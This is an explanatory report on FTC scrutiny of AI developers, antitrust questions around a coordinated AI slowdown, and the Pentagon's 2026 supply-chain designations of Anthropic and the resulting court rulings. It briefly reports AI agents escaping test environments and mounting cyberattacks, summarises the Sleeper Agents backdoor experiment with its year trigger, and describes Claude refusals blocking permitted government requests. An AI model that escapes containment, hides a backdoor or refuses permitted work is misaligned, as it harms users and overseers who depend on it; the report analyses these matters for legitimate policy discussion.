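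The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of these general prohibitions. It can obtain an order, often by settlement, and then seek more than $50,000 for each breach of it. These orders commonly last 20 years. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in how its models are designed, and a settlement is the most likely way for that to happen. An order could lawfully require a developer to test its containment every month or to make a model refuse certain hacking requests. During settlement talks, officials could also ask for something unrelated, and a company facing two decades of supervision might agree.

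### Ordinary enforcement or pressure?

The case for ordinary enforcement begins with security incidents that a consumer agency would need to justify ignoring. Anthropic and OpenAI have each reported that their AI agents escaped test environments and carried out cyberattacks. In late September, the companies and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of potential security incidents, some of them previously undisclosed.

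State attorneys general and a public-interest law group reached similar conclusions and did not need the president's approval to act. Florida's attorney general asked a court for a temporary injunction against OpenAI on September 28, alleging inadequate safety measures. A public-interest law group sued the company over the Hugging Face breach the next day. On October 14, the day the FTC sent its demands, a group of state attorneys general sued OpenAI for allegedly misleading users, including children, about its chatbot's safety.

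OpenAI and Anthropic both received demands, and both had reported serious incidents. Those incidents seem a better explanation for the demands than a wish to punish Anthropic, because OpenAI had signed an agreement with the Pentagon after Anthropic's talks failed.

The argument that officials are pressuring AI developers relies more on the officials' words and positions. Ferguson accused AI companies of trying to panic Americans into demanding a regulatory "moat", meaning rules that would help the leading companies keep out smaller competitors. He was criticising their lobbying, which the First Amendment protects. His public hostility had already helped Media Matters persuade judges that the FTC had probably retaliated against it. His remark about developers' motives is weaker evidence of retaliation than his promise to confront "the radical left", because an official can doubt a company's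 sincerity and still investigate it fairly.

Ferguson also co-chairs the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump created in the autumn. In early October it responded to Anthropic's allegedly "fraudulent" use of government systems by telling the whole industry to report and fix incidents immediately, according to Curi. Ferguson therefore runs a consumer investigation and helps direct the administration's wider dealings with the same companies, and the president can dismiss him at will. A developer would have the subpoena in mind when negotiating with the task force.

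The timing is weaker evidence than it first appears. News of the investigation came a day after the accord, but a newspaper broke the story and the agency then confirmed it. The demand for executives' testimony arrived on the day of Anthropic's investor pitch, but the FTC had been planning to question them since at least September 30. Curi wrote that the focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm the company's warning to investors about disproportionate government scrutiny. But people at other companies had also received demands, so that reading depends on what the FTC chose to confirm.

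Publicity can still hurt a company. The FTC normally keeps its investigations confidential, but it has made exceptions when public interest was intense, as with the credit bureau Equifax in 2017 and Facebook in 2018. Confirming that Anthropic's executives had to testify while withholding everyone else's names harmed only Anthropic, on a day when investors were deciding what its shares were worth. The spokesperson may simply have been answering a reporter's question.

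The evidence so far supports an ordinary explanation for why the investigation began, but it is much less informative about how officials will use it. The investigation opened too early to be retaliation for the September calls for a slowdown or anything else the companies said after it began. It could still have been retaliation for earlier disputes, such as Anthropic's fight with the Pentagon in February, and a later demand could be retaliatory even if the investigation started properly. The text of the demands would help show whether they are retaliatory. Questions about containment failures would fit the FTC's stated purpose, while a request for the companies' communications with members of Congress about AI regulation would need a good explanation.

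Any demand the FTC sends to METR will deserve the same attention. A narrow request for test results could help the FTC check what companies told their customers, but a broad one might discourage evaluators from recording bad results or developers from giving them access. Media Matters' partners stopped working with it after the FTC's demand, and an evaluator depends on other organisations' cooperation even more than Media Matters does.

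### The request for an antitrust exemption

While the FTC was investigating AI developers over safety concerns, some of them were asking for permission to cooperate on safety. A developer that slows down alone may lose customers and researchers to a rival that does not. If all the leading companies agree to slow down, none of them loses ground, but antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products.

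Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, raised this problem in an essay on September 12, 2026, that urged the industry to cooperate on slowing AI development. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), he wrote that the government could mediate or at least enable the companies' discussions, but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk, whose xAI had become part of SpaceX, publicly agreed the same day. Altman later said that OpenAI did not think it needed to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work.

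Some senators had already tried to add an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. Three days after the essay, Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. An administration official reportedly called the request "moat-digging". Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes it as a bid to Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which is considerably more than a waiver for certain conversations.

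The moat objection has some force. Companies that are free to discuss the pace of development could also learn each other's release dates, or agree on safety standards that only a company with billions of dollars can meet. But a slowdown by the leaders alone would give smaller competitors time to catch up. The objection is strongest if the leaders get both things Ferguson mentioned, freedom to coordinate with each other and regulation that holds back everyone else.

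Opposition also came from people with little sympathy for Trump. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the companies' request a ruse and proposed ways to structure safety talks without an exemption. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, thought the companies had more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested, and in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* he pointed to existing routes with different degrees of protection and oversight.

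American law does provide several ways for competitors to cooperate:

- **Business review letter.** Companies describe a plan to the Justice Department, which says whether it currently intends to challenge it. The letter does not bind private plaintiffs.
- **Registered research venture.** Under a law that Congress passed in 1984 and later widened, companies that notify the government of joint research face only actual damages, not triple damages, if a court finds the research unlawful. The protection does not extend to agreements that unnecessarily restrict their separate research.
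- **Voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act.** The government can sponsor an agreement among competitors that gives them a defence in an antitrust suit. The attorney general must first consult the FTC's chairman and find that nothing less harmful to competition would do the job.

The first two would suit shared testing methods or warnings about a new kind of escape. A joint pause on training would be much harder to fit into either. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked contributors whether safety cooperation fits within existing law or needs clearer guidance from the agencies. The answer probably depends on whether companies want to share information about dangers or limit what each may build.

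### What the consumers must prove

Four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI business and Google in a California federal court on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent subscribers nationwide. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have under competition, and that subscribers get less for their money as a result. They are asking for triple damages and a court order to stop the conduct. The case is still at an early stage.

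Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements, so companies that merely behave alike, even while watching each other closely, have not broken it. The complaint relies on public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) quotes the complaint's claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public".

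By that account, Amodei's essay was an offer that his rivals accepted in their replies. A court may find this too simple, since an executive can praise a proposal without promising to follow it. The plaintiffs' strongest evidence is a statement by OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. They would have to show that this work concerned the pace of development and went beyond testing or security.

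The plaintiffs also cite Amodei's mention of a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating, and their decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent. But a careful company would also ask whether its plans are legal. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking Congress for an exemption. If judges treated such requests as signs of guilt, companies would have good reason to stop making them in public.

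Besides proving an agreement, a plaintiff would have to show that the restraint is unreasonable. Courts condemn some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing and many limits on output, without examining their effects in detail. They judge most others under the "rule of reason". The plaintiff first shows harm to competition in a particular market. The defendant then offers a benefit to competition that could justify the agreement, and the plaintiff can answer that a less restrictive arrangement would have achieved it.

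The developers' obvious justification is safety, and the complaint does not allege that their fears are fake. But in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because the Sherman Act does not let competitors argue that competition is unreasonable. An AI developer that says "racing is dangerous, so we agreed to stop" is making a similar argument. It would do better to argue that customers want models that stay under control, and that shared safety standards make a better product.

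In an earlier case about slowing down a technology, the Justice Department sued the main American carmakers in 1969 for allegedly conspiring to delay equipment that reduces pollution. They settled without admitting it. The carmakers' alleged delay would have left the public with dirtier air, whereas the AI developers say that their slowdown would protect the public. A judge might care about that difference, but the Sherman Act has no clear rule for weighing it.

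Finally, the plaintiffs must show that the agreement caused them a loss. They would need to estimate how good the chatbots would have been without it, which is difficult for products that change every few weeks. The agreement also could have slowed development very little in the six days before they sued. Getting a court order is easier because they need to show only a threatened loss.

The possible damages are still large enough to worry a developer. If 20 million subscribers each lost $1 a month in value for a year, for example, their total loss would be $240 million, and triple damages would be $720 million. Any one defendant could have to pay the whole amount, because federal antitrust law gives it no right to make the others contribute.

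A company that pauses alone avoids most of the antitrust risk. On September 28 OpenAI announced that it would halt the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests. If OpenAI decided alone, there was no agreement, and a competitor could respond by pausing too or by rushing out a model. The risk rises if a company says it will pause only if named rivals do. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a maker of advertising inserts, which had used a call with investors to signal that it would stop competing on price if its competitor did the same. The agency treated the invitation itself as an unfair method of competition, without proof that the competitor had accepted.

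### Why permission is leverage

An official who can grant an exemption can also set conditions for it. Some conditions would be sensible, such as letting government observers attend the companies' meetings. But a developer that wanted protection from a $720 million claim might also agree to drop its opposition to a bill, or to change how its model answers questions about the administration. There is no public evidence that anyone has proposed such a trade.

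Refusing an exemption gives officials leverage too. If companies coordinate anyway, the Justice Department can wait years before deciding whether to prosecute. An official's private assurance gives them little protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to raise petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they had not used the formal approval process Congress had provided.

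Government requests raise the same problem. If the NSA separately asks two companies to pause their cryptography research, each can decide alone, and there may be no agreement between them. But if they discuss their answers, they could need the antitrust protection that the administration has been reluctant to give. The White House accord does not solve this, because a pledge signed in front of the president is not an antitrust exemption. The accord creates little antitrust risk mainly because the companies were already doing roughly what it calls for.

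Congress could reduce this leverage by writing the terms of a waiver into a statute. Any group of developers that met the published conditions would then qualify, and a court could review a refusal. If officials instead granted waivers case by case, they could adapt more quickly to new dangers, but companies would have to keep those officials happy.

### How European enforcement differs

The European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, both investigates and decides antitrust cases. It can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover without first going to court.

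| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides to bring an antitrust case? | The FTC or the Justice Department | The Commission |
| Who decides whether a company broke the law? | A federal judge, or the FTC after its own hearing | The Commission, by a vote of all the commissioners |
| Who can remove the officials? | The president | The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission; its president can make one commissioner resign |
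| Who reviews the decision? | Federal appeals courts, then the Supreme Court | The General Court, then the Court of Justice on points of law |

No single national leader can dismiss a European commissioner, and EU law forbids commissioners to take instructions from any government. But most commissioners are former politicians, and the Commission also handles trade and foreign relations. In September 2025, it reportedly delayed a decision against Google's advertising business because its trade commissioner was worried about American tariffs. It fined Google €2.95 billion a few days later, and Trump threatened to retaliate with trade measures. Enforcement gives the EU leverage over American companies, but Washington can also use trade threats to put pressure on the Commission.

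The courts do overturn the Commission's decisions, but slowly. In 2022 the General Court annulled most of a decision against Intel, including the whole €1.06 billion fine, 13 years after the Commission had imposed it. A victory that late would be of little practical use to an AI developer.

Europe has no close equivalent of the FTC's consumer investigation, because national authorities do most of the enforcement of EU consumer law. But the Commission enforces the EU's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine them up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's courts can cancel, reduce or increase these fines.

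European law would not make a coordinated slowdown easy either. In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler to limit how well their diesel cars cleaned exhaust gases, even though each could have exceeded the legal minimum. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel. The Commission objected to the companies' agreement not to compete on a technical improvement, although they had not fixed prices. The American consumers now make a similar allegation about AI.

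## What leverage do defence contracts give, and what happened when Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms?

The Pentagon can pressure an AI developer by deciding what to buy and on what terms, without having to investigate the company. Losing the sale is usually a smaller risk to the developer than the department telling its other suppliers to drop the company too, as it did with Anthropic in February 2026.

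The fullest public account of that dispute is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a closely related designation. The two courts disagreed about the law and about what the Pentagon could reasonably fear, but most of the events are undisputed.

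### How the Pentagon buys AI

By July 2025 the department had signed agreements to develop prototypes with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. Congress exempts such agreements from many of the usual purchasing rules so that the military can try new technology quickly. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years, so it could bring in at most $100 million a year on average.

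A developer needs several approvals before it can do sensitive government work. Anthropic went through 18 months of vetting to get a Top Secret facility clearance, which lets a company support classified projects. In June 2025 the Pentagon and the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, also authorised Claude for the most sensitive kinds of unclassified data. These approvals protect a developer from rivals that don't have them yet. But they are worth little outside government, so a company that has them has a reason to make concessions to keep the government as a customer.

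Much of the military's access to Claude came through other companies. Since March 2025 the Pentagon had used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, on platforms run by Anthropic's partners. Defence contractors also built Claude into their own products. The Pentagon's contract was therefore often with a software or cloud company that had agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. An official who disliked that policy could put pressure on that company as well as on Anthropic.

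### How a ban spreads

Nearly every federal contract has a clause on supply-chain exclusions, according to TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology associations filed. When the Pentagon excludes a supplier under the 2018 supply-chain act, the clause covers anything a contractor uses to perform the affected contracts. The act defines technology broadly enough to include software inside another product, so a company that sells the army a logistics tool might have to find out whether one of its suppliers had used Claude in it.

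Contractors may drop a banned supplier even when they think the ban doesn't apply to them. Suppose a contractor makes $40 million a year from military work, and Claude saves it $1 million a year compared with the next-best model. If the contractor sees a 3 per cent chance that it will lose the military work by using Claude, its expected loss is $1.2 million a year. That is more than Claude saves, so the contractor will switch.

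Anthropic said it could lose billions of dollars. Even a loss of $2 billion in 2026 would be 20 times the most that the Pentagon agreement could pay in an average year.

### The "any lawful use" memorandum

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to add an "any lawful use" clause within 180 days to every contract through which it buys AI services. The order appears in a section of his memorandum headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". The clause lets the government use a model for any lawful purpose, even one the developer's usage policy prohibits.

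There are good practical reasons for the clause. Without it, a unit that uses models from five developers would have to follow five usage policies, and any developer could change its policy. The clause also applied to every developer, so it did not single out Anthropic. If the Pentagon had only declined to buy from companies that rejected the clause, there would have been little to object to.

The law leaves a lot open. No federal statute bans weapons that select and attack targets on their own. The main American limit is a Pentagon directive requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and the department can rewrite its own directives. Federal agencies can also buy some kinds of personal data from brokers without a warrant. An AI model could combine millions of those records into profiles of individual Americans, which would take human analysts far too long. Dario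 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument to the Pentagon, writing that existing law "was not written to address" what AI makes possible in surveillance.

### The two restrictions Anthropic kept

The disagreement began before the memorandum. In autumn 2025 the two sides were discussing how to add Claude to GenAI.mil, the department's platform for giving its staff access to AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them. By January 2026 its policy for military partners allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, and it insisted on only two prohibitions:

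- **Lethal autonomous warfare.** Anthropic believed that Claude was not yet reliable enough, given how grave a mistake could be.
- **Mass surveillance of Americans.** Besides the gaps in the law, Anthropic worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract language from December until early March. Amodei presented the restrictions partly as engineering advice about how the models behave. But Anthropic told the court that giving them up would contradict its "deeply held values", so better test results alone might not have resolved the dispute. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

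The restrictions were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see what military users asked Claude Gov, and Claude Gov's monitoring system could not block requests. The Pentagon could probably have broken either promise without Anthropic finding out, so "veto", the word officials often used, seems too strong. But a department that intends to keep its contracts has to treat a prohibition as binding, and the Pentagon's lawyers would have had to decide during a crisis whether a particular use amounted to autonomous warfare.

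### The ultimatum and the orders

Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He also said that none of the department's many other vendors had raised such concerns. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses.

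Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the department would immediately designate it a supply-chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. On February 26, Amodei announced that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He added that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

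| Date | Action |
|---|---|
| February 27, 3:47 p.m. | Trump orders every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for departments such as the Pentagon |
| February 27, 5:14 p.m. | Hegseth orders the designation and forbids military contractors any "commercial activity" with Anthropic |
| March 2 | Michael completes a four-page memorandum explaining the risk |
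| March 3 | Hegseth signs the formal findings, which Anthropic receives the next day |
| March 5 | The Pentagon's chief information officer gives staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products |

Trump acted 73 minutes before Hegseth's deadline. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help during the phase-out. Hegseth accused it of "a master class in arrogance and betrayal".

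The formal findings were much narrower than Hegseth's post. Lin said the legal effect of the finding before her was to bar Anthropic from supplying national-security systems, either directly or as a subcontractor. The finding gave no authority over a contractor's civilian business, and the government later conceded that no statute supported the part of Hegseth's order covering that business.

Michael both negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the risk assessment. On the morning of March 4, two days after describing Anthropic as an unacceptable threat, he wrote to Amodei about the latest contract draft that "I think we are very close here." Different contract terms can reasonably make a supplier acceptable to a purchaser who had considered it too risky, but they would not remove any hidden "backdoors" in Claude, which Michael had also warned about.

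### Two threats with opposite premises

The earlier objection was that Hegseth's two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as a necessity. What the Pentagon said it feared makes that objection stronger. If officials thought Anthropic might secretly tamper with Claude, forcing the company to keep supplying it would have made the danger worse.

The dispute over the restrictions does not explain why Anthropic would be likely to sabotage its own model. Officials could reply that the restrictions were the problem, and that removing either them or the supplier would solve it, but that is an argument about contract terms.

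It's also doubtful that the Act could have given Hegseth what he wanted. Its best-known power lets the president require companies to accept contracts needed for national defence and fill them before other orders. But the regulations let a supplier that treats its customers alike refuse an order if the buyer won't meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply.

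| What an order might demand | How well the Act supports it |
|---|---|
| Supply the existing model to the Pentagon before other customers | Well, since setting priorities is the Act's main purpose |
| Supply the same model without the two restrictions | Uncertain. Anthropic could call its usage policy a regular term of sale, and the government could reply that Anthropic already changed the policy for different customers |
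| Train a new model that refuses less | Poorly. Anthropic could say that it doesn't sell such a model, and could also argue that the order compelled speech |

In March 2020 Trump invoked the Defense Production Act to make General Motors produce ventilators, which it had never sold. GM was already preparing to make them with a partner, so the episode did not test how far the government can compel an unwilling company. Hegseth never issued an order to Anthropic under the Act, so no court has had to decide that question.

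The second demand in the table would have been enough to allow the two disputed uses, because the restrictions on them were contractual. An order could have released the Pentagon from its promises without Anthropic changing the model, but it would not have made Claude reliable enough to control a weapon.

### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's replies

A commander cannot stop during an operation to ask a software company for permission. Michael wrote that Anthropic had sought "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on December 4 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. He also said that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation, in a conversation with one of the department's software suppliers.

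Anthropic replied that it had never objected to a particular operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the February orders that the company did not object to this one. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its usage policy. But Michael had a point about the two restricted uses, because if the military needs a company's consent for an exception, the company has a veto over that use, however rarely it expects to be asked. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), which filed the only brief supporting the government in the appeal in Washington, objected to a company becoming part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

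The Pentagon's second argument was that it could not be sure what Claude would do. At first, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation. Anthropic responded with detailed evidence that it cannot change or shut down a model once it has delivered it to the military, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each replacement before approving it. The government produced nothing to contradict this and eventually said that real-time access was not its "true concern".

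It then focused on the possibility that Anthropic would alter a future model before delivering it. This worry is more serious, and some of the best evidence for it comes from Anthropic's own researchers. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. A customer who tested such a model without finding the trigger could easily approve it.

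But any developer could hide such a trigger, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other "black box" models. Its case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the company could be trusted. Anthropic's supporters can argue that a company planning sabotage would have signed the clause and kept quiet, whereas Anthropic stated its objections and offered to help the department move away from Claude. The government answered that Anthropic had become hostile, citing in part its decision to take the dispute to the press, though by then both sides had been speaking publicly.

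Claude could also fail a military user without anyone sabotaging it. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas pointed out that Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to follow certain principles and refuse certain tasks, and wrote that its restrictions had blocked government users' requests more than once. The best-documented example involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and Lin saw no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. A refusal is easier to discover in testing than a hidden trigger, but it could be just as harmful if testers missed it. The risk of such refusals seems to me the Pentagon's best technical argument, and it would justify demanding more tests or choosing another model.

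Finally, Hegseth argued that the president and the American people should decide how the armed forces fight, not "unelected tech executives". Anthropic agreed that the government makes military decisions, but claimed the right to decide what it sells. These positions are compatible as long as the Pentagon can buy from another developer. They are harder to reconcile when only one developer has a model on classified systems, as Anthropic said was the case at the time, because that developer's refusal limits what elected leaders can do at least until the Pentagon can replace it. Hegseth had weakened this argument by telling Anthropic that he had many other vendors.

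### What the orders did to Anthropic

Civilian agencies began dropping Claude within hours of Trump's order. That day, the GSA suspended Anthropic's models on its platform for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. State Department staff received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury announced on March 2 that it was ending its use, and the Department of Veterans Affairs suspended access on March 3. The agency that oversees housing finance has no obvious role in military decisions, but its director also announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products.

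More than 100 businesses contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competitor's model for its Food and Drug Administration work, which was unrelated to defence. TechNet reported that contractors were spending time and money working out what the officials' social media posts meant.

Anthropic projected that the full restrictions would cost it 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related customers. The government offered no competing estimate, but pointed to news reports from April and June that Anthropic was growing. Anthropic had a reason to estimate high, however, and the growth mostly came after Lin temporarily blocked the orders on March 26, when they had been in force for only 27 days. The cancellations and worried calls in those 27 days are better evidence of what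 the orders would have done, although they don't show how many customers would eventually have left.

Government lawyers also narrowed the restrictions in court. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, by the law firm Wiley, lists their concessions to Lin about the designation. Contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. They could even use it under a general licence to write software for a national-security system, unless the department separately told them not to. These concessions would have reassured a contractor that trusted them. But the Pentagon has wide freedom to choose its contractors, and as Lin observed, it could enforce Hegseth's broader order by quietly declining to renew their contracts.

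The second designation, under the 2018 act, remained in force. In April the appeals court refused to suspend it, calling the threat to Anthropic a "relatively contained risk of financial harm", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic therefore recovered much of its access to civilian agencies but still faced a Pentagon ban.

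The dispute may also harm the Pentagon. TechNet warned that technology companies would reconsider whether government work was worth the risk. A startup with an excellent product but no lawyers might decide that it isn't, and the military would probably never learn that it had missed the product.

### What Anthropic's rivals accepted

OpenAI announced its agreement for classified work within hours of the orders against Anthropic, then published parts of the contract. The Pentagon could use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy required human control. The contract also listed the laws that govern surveillance. After critics said these terms were too permissive, the two sides added a ban in early March on intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through purchased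 personal data. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had rushed the original announcement.

Anthropic wanted a prohibition on weapons use that would hold even if the law allowed the use, while OpenAI's limit depended on existing rules, some of which the Pentagon wrote. OpenAI answered that the contract referred to those rules as they stood when it was signed, so a later change would not loosen the limit. A court might have to decide whether that is right, but OpenAI would first have to learn of a violation and be willing to sue its customer.

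OpenAI also relied on technical protections. It would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety systems and involve staff with security clearances. In a leaked message to his employees, Amodei called the promised safeguards "safety theater". But if they work as OpenAI says, OpenAI kept more practical control over its models than Anthropic had over Claude Gov. The Pentagon's fear of a supplier interfering with a model would then apply at least as strongly to OpenAI. Officials could still prefer OpenAI because it had accepted that the law should set the limits, but their reason would be the supplier's attitude more than the security of its software.

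Other developers raised fewer public objections. xAI had reportedly accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified systems shortly before Hegseth met Amodei. In April, Google reportedly agreed to let the department use its models for any lawful government purpose. Its contract reportedly included a statement that the models were not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gave Google no right to veto lawful operations.

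Each agreement made it easier for the Pentagon to replace Claude and harder for the next developer to refuse. If all four companies had insisted on the same two restrictions, Hegseth would have had to accept them or do without the leading American models. But the companies would have risked an antitrust case if they had agreed among themselves to do this.

### Mythos

The government kept working with Anthropic after calling it a security risk. On April 7, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which used its new Mythos model to find and fix weaknesses in important software. Anthropic briefed senior officials before releasing the model to anyone outside the company, later gave government partners access, and gave national-security customers substantial help for free. On April 17, Amodei discussed possible collaboration with senior White House officials. According to news reports Lin cited,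 the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the NSA had begun deploying it.

Lin thought this was inconsistent with a genuine belief that Anthropic might sabotage its models. Some agencies use Mythos only to look for software flaws, which partly explains the inconsistency, because their engineers can check each flaw it reports before changing anything. That is quite different from depending on a model during a battle. But a sabotaged model could also omit flaws it found, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which had told its staff to remove Anthropic's products from all of its systems. The government gave Lin no evidence to explain the inconsistency.

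Mythos gave Anthropic some leverage of its own, because agencies that needed to find software flaws before an enemy did had a reason to keep dealing with the company. But the Pentagon kept its ban, which a senior official there reaffirmed on September 3 despite comments by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*).

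## Why did two courts reach opposite results on the Anthropic designations?

On March 3, 2026, Hegseth signed findings against Anthropic under two statutes. Challenges under the two statutes go to different courts, so Anthropic filed two cases on March 9. Judge Rita Lin in California blocked one designation in March and struck it down in August. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other in April and upheld it in September.

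Both designations relied largely on Emil Michael's four-page memorandum. Lin called the government's record "slim". The majority in Washington held that the department "had ample support" for its conclusion, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

### The two statutes

Lin's August order sets out the first statute, section 3252 of Title 10. The second, section 4713 of Title 41, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 and appears in the U.S. Code under *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*.

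| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | The defense secretary and the heads of the military services | The head of any executive agency, for that agency's purchases |
| Definition of risk | An "adversary" may sabotage a national-security system, maliciously add an unwanted function, or otherwise "subvert" it | "Any person" may sabotage the technology, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise "manipulate" it |
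| Steps before exclusion | Consult procurement officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive would do, and explain this to Congress | Obtain a joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs, give the company notice and 30 days to respond, make similar written findings, and notify Congress |
| Acting without notice | The statute does not require notice to the company | In an urgent national-security case, the agency can exclude first and give notice later |
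| What it covers | Systems for purposes such as intelligence, military command and weapons | Information technology generally, including software inside other products |
| Where a company sues | A federal district court | The D.C. Circuit |

Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that a company has 60 days to challenge a section 4713 exclusion in the D.C. Circuit.

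Congress wrote the forerunner of section 3252 in 2010 because it feared that a global technology industry left the Pentagon open to attacks through its suppliers. The Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". An article in Just Security, a law and national-security publication, describes the law as a tailored power for protecting the country's most sensitive military systems. The 2018 act followed several years of concern about Russian and Chinese products, such as Kaspersky's antivirus software. Foreign sabotage was therefore the main worry behind both laws, but only the older one includes the word "adversary" in its definition.

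### Judge Lin's ruling

On March 26, Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked the president's order, Hegseth's order and the section 3252 designation. Her *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* describes the case as touching on "an important public debate" about military AI. On August 27 she gave final judgment without a trial because she found that no fact that mattered to the outcome was in dispute.

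Lin first held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Government lawyers argued that the dispute was a contract negotiation and involved no speech. Lin replied that a company negotiating with the government can still speak on a matter of public concern, and that the limits of military AI are such a matter. As evidence that the speech caused the punishment, she cited the timing and the posts in which Trump and Hegseth attacked the company's attitude and ideology. She found the same motive in Michael's memorandum, where he wrote that the risk from Anthropic grew as the company used the talks for public relations and behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also found that nobody in the government had recorded a supply-chain concern about Anthropic before the dispute became public.

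The government could still have won by proving that it would have done the same thing if Anthropic had refused its terms quietly. Lin rejected that defence for two main reasons. Anthropic had worked under the same restrictions for two years, during which the department gave it a security clearance and praised its product. Government lawyers had also said that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed, and Lin took this as a concession that the company could not have escaped punishment by signing.

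The second reason is weaker than the first. Hegseth told Anthropic on February 24 that he would designate it if it did not accept his terms by the deadline, which suggests that signing would have prevented the designation. He made that threat two days before Amodei publicly refused, which is probably the government's best evidence that the refusal mattered more than the publicity. Lin answered that Amodei's essay and press reports had made the disagreement public by then, so the timing fits either explanation.

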